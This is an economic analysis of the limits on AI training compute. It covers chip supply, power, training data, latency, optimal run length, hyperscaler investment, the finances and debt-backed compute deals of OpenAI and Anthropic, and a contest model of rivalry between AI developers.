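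Supply has since kept well ahead of what a 2e29 FLOP run would need. The study estimates that such a run takes almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would have to make about 100 million for one developer to get that many. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total passes 100 million in the second half of 2027. Growth has slowed, though. According to Epoch AI, the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

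More money can do little to raise total chip output within a year. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI who studies compute, told Scientific American in *What is the AI compute crunch* that memory makers wanted to expand but lacked factory space, and that the few companies able to build such factories were fully booked. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?* cites Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who said in February 2026 that there would be no relief until 2028.

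Three years is long enough for some expansion of chip production. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years, because the manufacturing equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory takes four to five years. Existing factories could also switch to AI chips if Nvidia outbid the makers of phones and computers for wafers. If TSMC devoted all of its most advanced production to AI until 2030, the largest possible training run would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP, provided packaging and memory kept up.

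Suppliers also have reason to be cautious. Dwarkesh points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that new factories for data centre components pay off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A chip buyer who needs capacity for one generation of models doesn't provide demand for that long.

### Power and buildings

The study's power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double their output per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

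27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

That was slightly more than the largest campus anyone was then planning, so the run would probably have to use several sites.

Electricity is affordable. A gas power plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost around $17,000. Even if a developer paid for new gas plants with carbon capture, which cost more, power would add only about 20% to the hardware bill. Epoch AI expected that figure to reach 40% by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient.

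The difficulty with supplying power is how long it takes. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but an electrical transformer can take two years to arrive, a new plant may wait five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten. Developers can shorten the wait by generating power on site, but they still need turbines, and Heim notes that the turbine industry had not grown for a decade before AI companies started ordering.

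It's no longer clear that power is the tightest limit, at least in the United States. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects the country to add 20 gigawatts a year without much trouble and thinks memory and processors will run short instead, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company might have chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power and cooling. Power is a firmer limit elsewhere. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the UK's.

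Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. It used satellite images, permits and company statements to date the start of land clearing, the first operation, and the point at which the site passed one gigawatt. Where it had no direct evidence of operation, it usually assumed that a building started operating 150 days after its roof was finished. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range across sites of just over a year to about 3.6 years, which includes planned completion dates that builders may miss. One of the fastest was Colossus 2, which had no computing power in February 2025, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that October and twice as many the following April.

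The computing power of the largest single site has been growing more slowly than that of training runs. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or grown 3.3-fold a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year over the long run. A developer can make up the difference for a while by using more of the site, running it for longer or switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run at that date would require about 2.8e28 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the whole of Hyperion would take a little over seven months to complete that run in 16-bit arithmetic, or under four months in 8-bit.

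Larger projects also take longer to start. By Epoch AI's estimate, a developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A data centre for $3 billion of compute takes one to two years, and sites or power stations for $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three. Each tenfold increase adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Some projects are faster, such as the first stage of Colossus 1, which xAI finished in 122 days. OpenAI also planned to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, so its budget doesn't yet show the predicted slowdown. Even with a slowdown, Epoch AI had said, training runs could keep growing for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

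### Training data

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The compute for a run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining the two gives

training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

so a run with 30 times as much data can use 900 times as much compute. In 2024, the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. The indexed web held about 500 trillion after the removal of duplicates, enough for about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion or so. The study's range for data is very wide because nobody knows how much of this material is good enough to use, how often a model can usefully see it, or how many words a picture is worth.

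Money cannot make the web much larger, but it can pay for synthetic data. A model generates many answers to a problem, and a program keeps those that pass a check. Epoch AI estimated that generating enough good data this way would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the cost. It left synthetic data out of its ceilings because developers had not yet shown that the method worked for pre-training at the largest scale.

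Reinforcement learning has since shifted some of the demand from text to tasks with checkable answers. For GPT-5, good tasks seem to have been scarcer than text. A company can pay experts to write more tasks within a year, so it can ease this part of the data limit faster than anyone can build a chip factory, at least in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

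### Delay inside and between clusters

During training, chips process data in batches and update the model's parameters after each one. The next batch has to wait for that update. Within a batch, the calculation must pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so beyond some size a run can't finish in nine months, however many chips it has.

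Epoch AI calculated that communication within one server delays each batch by at least about 110 microseconds per layer. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, where signals have to pass between many servers, the delay would be about 400 microseconds. The resulting ceiling on training runs is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, at least 15 times the feasible run for 2030. Buying more of the same chips would not raise this ceiling. Engineers would have to change the network, put more chips in each server, or find a way to use larger batches without wasting data.

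The distance between data centres limits a training run less than the capacity of the links between them does. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining data centres across the United States, the delay for each update would be about 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough for about 6e31 FLOP. With a single 2024 switch, however, sites would need about five seconds to exchange one update for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would cap the run at 3e28 FLOP. Companies can raise this cap by buying more switches and laying more fibre, which would cost little compared with the chips.

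### Why a run should not last too long

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts a run early gets more time but has to use older chips and methods. Suppose the run must end on a fixed date, and the developer settles the hardware and the method at the start. If the two together improve at a rate g, the effective compute of a run lasting L years is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

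This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both trends, the 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is gradual. By the same formula, a 12-month run achieves only 6% less than the best one, and an 18-month run achieves 30% less. A three-month run achieves two-thirds of the maximum with about a third of the chip time, so a developer who pays by the hour has reason to stop well short of nine months. Spending more can't extend the useful length, and faster progress shortens it. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months.

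Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, assuming the number and quality of chips kept growing as before.

### How long the labs can outgrow the supply

The largest developers don't have to wait for factories to make more chips if they can take over existing ones from other users. At the end of 2025, the five largest probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The rest served smaller AI companies, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and social media posts. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the total.

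Epoch AI illustrates how long this headroom could last with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, then

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share rises to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. It would reach 100% after about 5.6 years, although other users would presumably not give up every chip. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as in the latest measurement, the share would reach 100% after 3.7 years. It would also reach 100% sooner if all five of the largest developers grew this fast, because together they started with a larger share.

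In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. The deal gave Anthropic far more compute within months but did not increase the world's supply.

Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would then have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI expects that spending to be around $1 trillion in 2027 and thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. The largest run could keep growing quickly for somewhat longer, because a developer can give it a bigger share of its own chips.

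### Testing whether money or supply binds

When supply is the limit, extra money raises the price of chip time. If companies prefer not to charge more, they have to ration their customers, and some of the money stays unspent because there is nothing to buy. Chip-hour prices, rationing and unspent cash therefore all give some evidence of whether supply or money is the limit.

Prices showed little sign of a general shortage in 2025, when Blackwell was roughly doubling the computing power per dollar of chips each year. Memory was an early exception. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* reports that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December. The price of a chip-hour also rose in early 2026, by about 30% according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for one-year contracts on the H100, a chip that normally loses value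 with age. A 30% increase raises the cost of a 1e26 FLOP run from $140 million to about $180 million.

Rationing became obvious in the same months. In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users found they were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. The company tightened limits at peak times and blocked some outside tools from its flat-rate plans. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reported outages and said Anthropic was scheduling training around peak hours.

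This is weaker evidence than the price increases, because a flat-rate subscription needs limits even when chips are plentiful. A subscriber who uses a model ten times as much pays the same but costs the provider about ten times as much. Still, growth in demand makes a real shortage plausible. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold. Both estimates are rough, and a shortage would affect long requests, such as those from coding agents, well before short ones.

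The shortage also affected some companies more than others. When Anthropic capped usage, OpenAI said it would double its usage limits. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, blames Anthropic for underestimating demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and had indicated that losing some customers was better than overbuying. On this account, Anthropic was short of chips in 2026 because it had been unwilling to spend more earlier.

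Unspent cash is the hardest of the three to check because the labs don't regularly publish their balances, and the closest evidence is about borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion was to buy Google's AI chips. The lenders committed the full amount but release it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. Much of the money therefore couldn't be paid out until more hardware arrived. The lenders would probably have wanted these stages even without a shortage, though, because they can seize only equipment that exists. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

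In an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information called capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck. All three companies rent out AI chips and need outside money to buy them. Even the hyperscalers had little cash to spare. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital expenditure of five of them was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

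The evidence mostly suggests that neither chips nor money directly limited the size of the largest training run in 2025. Compute was getting cheaper, several developers could have trained something larger than Grok 4, and OpenAI chose to make its flagship smaller.

For 2026, prices and rationing both point to a shortage of supply, while the evidence on whether cash was short is mixed. Because of the supply shortage, a large run meant paying higher rent and turning customers away, but GPT-6 showed that one was still possible. Much of the disagreement about cash is about timing. In the spring of 2026, companies and lenders were committing money largely for chips and buildings due in 2027 and 2028, so a shortage of capital in 2026 would limit runs in those later years.

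## Why private investors supply the money

Investors pay for chips and data centres because they expect to earn more from them than the money costs. The same reasoning gives a rule for the size of a single training run. A company that wants the most profit should enlarge the run until another dollar of spending adds just one dollar of expected profit. If R(C) is the profit the company expects from a run costing C, before subtracting that cost, the best size is where

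dR/dC = 1

Profits in later years count at their present value, discounted for waiting and risk. The rule gives a definite size because returns diminish, with each further improvement in a model taking more compute than the one before.

Expected profit is an average over possible outcomes, so a very large but unlikely payoff can account for most of it. Suppose a developer can double a $500 million run to $1 billion, and the first company to build an AI that can do most office work will gain $2 trillion. The extra $500 million is worth spending if it raises the developer's chance of being that company by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000, even if the developer has no revenue today.

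Extra spending is justified only if it raises the developer's odds of winning the prize. A developer with a 10% chance has no reason to double its run if the smaller run would give it the same chance. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 4,000, so a sufficiently optimistic manager could use the rule to defend almost any budget. One has to look at what investors pay to find out what they actually believe.

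In November 2026, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That was about 22 times its annualized revenue from the previous quarter, when it made an operating loss. The buyers were paying for much larger future profits, but the price doesn't show how likely they thought those profits were. A company certain to be worth $1.5 trillion has the same expected value as one with a 15% chance of being worth $10 trillion and an 85% chance of being worth nothing.

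### What capital expenditure implies about beliefs

The hyperscalers spend far more than the AI developers do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital expenditure of the five largest, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
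| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figures are company forecasts, except for Microsoft's, which analysts supplied. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figures from signed leases and customer contracts. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out xAI and four smaller data centre owners, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

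The 2026 total equals about 2.4% of US GDP, twice the share of the year before. These companies used to pay for such investment out of profits. Their capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they now have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to spend more. Their spending therefore increasingly depends on what outside investors believe.

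Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for all this investment to make sense. They assume that companies add capital until the last dollar only just pays for itself, which is the rule above applied to a whole industry. In their model, the output Y of the AI sector depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here α is capital's share of output, which they set at one third. The last dollar of capital has to earn the return that investors require, r, plus the share of its value that it loses each year, δ:

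α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

In the model, the required return r is 15% a year and the depreciation rate δ is 25%, as if chips lasted four years, so each dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year. With r and δ fixed, the capital that companies want is proportional to productivity.

This lets them work backwards from spending to productivity. They treat the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022 as just enough to replace worn-out equipment, which implies a capital stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. They then suppose that productivity rose by some factor m shortly before 2024, and that the companies responded by investing $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, the sum of the totals for those four years. The money has to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock by the factor m, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years:

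620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m] = 2,452

This gives m ≈ 2.7. The companies are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive, and if the improvement is smaller, they are losing money on the last dollars they spend. About half of the $2,452 billion, or $1,250 billion, replaces equipment from the enlarged stock as it wears out.

At 40 cents on the dollar, the enlarged stock of about $1.67 trillion has to bring in about $670 billion a year, which is $420 billion more than the old one. For comparison, Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. (The hyperscalers also earn money from their AI chips through advertising and other cloud customers.)

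How firm is the factor of 2.7? Recalculating it with their formulas under different assumptions gives the following:

| Assumption changed | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Equipment lasts three years instead of four | 3.0 |
| Equipment lasts five years | 2.5 |
| Capital expenditure in 2027 only equals that of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2 |
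| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continues unchanged | 4.4 |

The required return cancels out when one compares capital before and after the boom, so it affects the result only if it changed in between. If investors became willing to accept lower returns on AI, the same spending would imply a smaller gain in productivity. Wachter and Wachter think the required return probably rose, which would imply a larger gain. The baseline is a bigger problem, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the 2022 spending was for AI.

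The factor also varies between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, if we treat each one's spending as a bet on its own AI business. Oracle started from only $5 billion, so its later spending looks much more ambitious.

Even an exact figure would describe only what managers appear to believe. They may overestimate the technology, or each may be counting on customers that only one of them can win. In either case, they would spend more than the productivity gain justifies. Cautious managers would invest too little, which would make the inferred gain too low. In the model, the whole gain has also already happened. If companies are partly building for AI models that don't exist yet, the current gain is smaller and more of the spending depends on gains that may not come.

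The same equations show how much investment a chance of further progress can justify. For 2029 and 2030, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump in productivity. That chance raises the capital stock that companies want by 78%, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, before anyone knows whether the jump will come. An unlikely jump justifies a large increase only if it would be enormous. A 5% chance of a 2.7-fold jump would raise the desired capital stock by only 7%, but a 5% chance of a hundredfold jump would nearly triple it. The model overstates how much investment unlikely jumps justify, because it assumes that companies can get the full price back for any capital they turn out not to need.

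They chose the 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than inferring it from investment. Their forecasts for 2030 depend on it. By then, AI adds about 5% to GDP with no further jump, 20% with one and 58% with two. For later years, they derive an annual chance of about 4% from share prices. Prices across the whole stock market seem to imply 7% real growth in dividends, and they attribute that growth to AI. This is a strong assumption, since most listed companies don't sell AI.

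If no further jump comes, AI investment settles at $441 billion a year, 60% below the estimate for 2027. The original gain was real in this scenario, but once companies have built what it justifies, they only need to replace what wears out. Capital spending can keep growing as it has only if investors keep raising their expectations, however large the original gain was.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

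OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026) reports that Brockman testified in May 2026, during OpenAI's court dispute with Elon Musk, that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, compared with about $30 million in 2017. That would be growth of about 2.3 times a year for nine years.

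Investors have to cover the difference. OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its operating loss in one quarter was $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

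OpenAI nevertheless raised the compute spending target it gave investors from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Over the same months, it lowered its projected cash burn to $278 billion. If the new target and the cash projection cover the same years, OpenAI expected customers to pay for at least two-thirds of the compute.

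Anthropic's accounts look quite different, and they are better documented than those of any other independent developer because it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares. Compute and infrastructure cost it 160% of its revenue in 2025 but only 55% in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

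Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The short-term purchases made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

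*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of that quarter. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. This evidence on unspent cash was missing for most of 2026. Anthropic held this money while paying a premium for chips and turning customers away, so at least for Anthropic, the supply of compute was a tighter limit than funding that year.

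That shortage came partly from Anthropic's caution about ordering too much. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Growth then turned out to be much higher.

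A company that would go bankrupt in a bad year has reason to spend less than the rule at the start of this section recommends, because that rule is based only on the average outcome. The richer the company gets, the closer it can come to following the rule, so a large share sale can raise its willingness to spend even if nobody's expectations change.

### Reconciling the totals for Anthropic's commitments

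Published totals for what Anthropic has promised to pay for compute range from $276 billion to $901 billion, mostly because journalists counted different things.

The lowest total for Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers is $276 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up the minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), even if it leaves the capacity unused. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven large contracts, including the one with SpaceX, and gets $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable.

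In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) starts with $417 billion of agreements and adds an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for chips between 2028 and 2031. The article describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. That cannot be right, because on that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started.

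By the end of June 2026, those two categories had grown to $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion, and agreements made after June added about $245 billion. These figures sum to $832 billion, close to the "roughly $800 billion" that Mowshowitz gives, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap and can't simply be added. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, gave it as $895.4 billion on 2 November, and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

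The $900.9 billion is the best overall figure, but Anthropic does not have to pay all of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total was for agreements that Anthropic could end or that still depended on conditions. One SpaceX contract, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But the total leaves out agreements without fixed prices, which could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

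The schedule of payments shows the risk better than the total does. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Payments after the first year would average about $117 billion a year through 2030. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $210 billion, three times the third-quarter rate.

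These payments are much more certain than the revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from customers who pay by usage.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Other companies buy most of the chips and buildings it uses, and borrow against its promise to pay rent. For example, in August 2026 Epoch AI traced $34.5 billion of this kind of debt for Google's chips.

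Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits when customers buy more of Google's chips, has also provided a backstop, which is a promise to cover part of the loss.

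The lenders chose between three kinds of loan, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the proceeds don't cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left from Anthropic's payments and the chips.

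The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B measures how much the lenders worried about Anthropic. It also reflects the A2 lenders' first claim on the proceeds of the chips, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop. If the A2 lenders had also demanded 8.5%, the interest would have cost another $660 million a year.

The gap implies a rough probability of default. If A2 is safe, lenders care only about average returns, and a default would cost the B lenders everything, then the two loans are equally attractive when the chance of default is about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. If the B lenders expected to recover half their money, the chance would be about 5% a year, or 23% over the lease. The true figures are probably lower, since lenders also want to be paid for bearing risk. Lenders seem to have thought that Anthropic would probably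 pay, but that there was a real chance it would not.

Lenders have good reason to judge Anthropic differently than shareholders do, because a loan at 8.5% earns no more than that even if the company becomes the most valuable in the world. A small chance of an enormous payoff can justify buying shares, but it doesn't help a lender, who needs a high chance of being paid on time. The lease, the claim on the chips and the backstop all raise that chance. As developers pay for more of their compute with debt, the amount they can raise depends less on the best possible outcome and more on the worst.

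Separate loans pay for the buildings. At five sites, project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Each company will rent its building to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which will provide the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer.

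The $3.2 billion loan for Lake Mariner has an interest rate of 7.75%, two percentage points higher than the A2 loan for the chips, even though Google is at least as established as Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that lenders worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise, which takes effect only when the lease on each finished building begins.

### The dispute over whether finance is the limit

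Epoch AI concluded that finance was not yet the limit, in part because lenders arranged much of the nearly $50 billion in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualised revenue took off and passed $47 billion that May. Lenders who did this when Anthropic was smaller should be willing to do more now that it is larger. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's help. The companies behind the chip deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for several developers in the same way by the end of 2028.

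The evidence is good for 2026 but weaker for later years. Only 13% of the chip debt relied on Anthropic and the chips alone, and nobody knows how much more the lenders would have lent on those terms. The larger plan also depends on Broadcom's guarantee. If each of the 20 gigawatts needed as much debt and as large a guarantee as the first deal, lenders would have to supply nearly $700 billion and Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $580 billion. At some point, lenders would presumably doubt that Broadcom could pay.

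Anthropic is most likely to default, leaving Broadcom to pay, if demand for AI collapses. Broadcom's own sales would then fall too, and the used chips that secure the loans would sell for little. The backstop therefore protects lenders well against trouble at Anthropic alone, but much less well against trouble across the whole industry.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. The money they invest can come back to them as cloud revenue, which makes them look stronger and helps them borrow. Such circular deals can be sound, because Anthropic gets real computing power and has real customers. But they make it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the demand comes from people who use AI, and they spread losses if that demand falls short of expectations. Epoch AI could still be right about 2026, because money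 can stay plentiful until lenders change their minds.

Epoch AI itself made a different argument in 2025. It expected investors to increase their spending in steps because the returns are so uncertain. Suppose a $1 trillion buildout has a 30% chance of returning $3 trillion and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is $900 billion, which is less than it costs, so nobody should pay for it. Now suppose investors can spend the first $100 billion, find out whether the rest will pay off, and stop if it won't. They then have a 70% chance of losing $100 billion and a 30% chance of gaining $2 trillion, for an expected gain of $530 billion.

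Investors can learn from a step only after the chips are running and customers have tried the models. Since larger projects take longer to build, each step takes longer than the last, and growth slows. As evidence, Epoch AI cited the disbelief of investors and chipmakers in early 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Epoch AI also said it could be wrong, because better tests might show models' economic value before customers do, and a determined builder can finish far sooner than usual, as xAI did with Colossus.

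Developers' budgets have not slowed yet, but the prediction that investors would proceed in steps has held up well. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2024 to 2027 is about a third of Altman's $7 trillion, but they decided on it year by year as revenue came in. Contracts also allow for steps. The lenders for Anthropic's chips release their money in stages, and Anthropic can still withdraw from some of its largest agreements. It also deliberately secures buildings early and commits to most of the chips later. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic can postpone the decision on most of the spending.

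Raising money in steps lets spending grow quickly while the news is good, but also lets it stop quickly. OpenAI is more exposed to a sudden stop than Anthropic, since it expects to use up $85 billion over two years and has to raise new money before it knows the results of the last round. A loss of confidence would not remove chips already running, so it would affect the largest runs a year or two later, when the next data centres would have opened.

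In early December 2026, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which were signs that the chip shortage was easing. If it keeps easing, developers will get chips for a larger run more easily. But lenders may find it harder to recover their money by selling chips after a default, and they would then ask for higher interest or stronger guarantees on the next loan.

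## Rivalry, founders' ambition and corporate prestige

A developer's chance of winning a large prize depends on its rivals' spending as well as its own. A company that would train a modest model if it had no rivals may train a much larger one to keep up. Profit alone can justify this choice, so it isn't necessarily a sign of vanity or error.

### The arithmetic of a race

Economists often model such rivalry as a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Several firms spend money to win one prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V, a firm that spends x while its rivals together spend S expects to gain

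V × x / (x + S) − x

It should stop when one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar:

V × S / (x + S)² = 1

When n firms are equally able, they all spend the same amount, so S = (n − 1)x and

x = V(n − 1) / n²

If five firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion, each spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion, or 80% of the prize. Each has a one in five chance of winning, so it expects to come out $40 billion ahead. The $160 billion covers everything a firm spends on the race, and its largest training run may be a small part of that. Corchón shows in *The theory of contests* that when more firms compete, each spends less but total spending rises, from 50% of the prize with two firms to 90% with ten.

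Every firm here follows the profit rule exactly. The waste arises because each extra dollar a firm expects to win is a dollar its rivals expect to lose. If all five agreed to spend a token amount, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected profit would be nearly $200 billion instead of $40 billion. But such an agreement would be fragile. If four of the firms halved their budgets to $80 billion, the fifth would do best by raising its own to about $246 billion.

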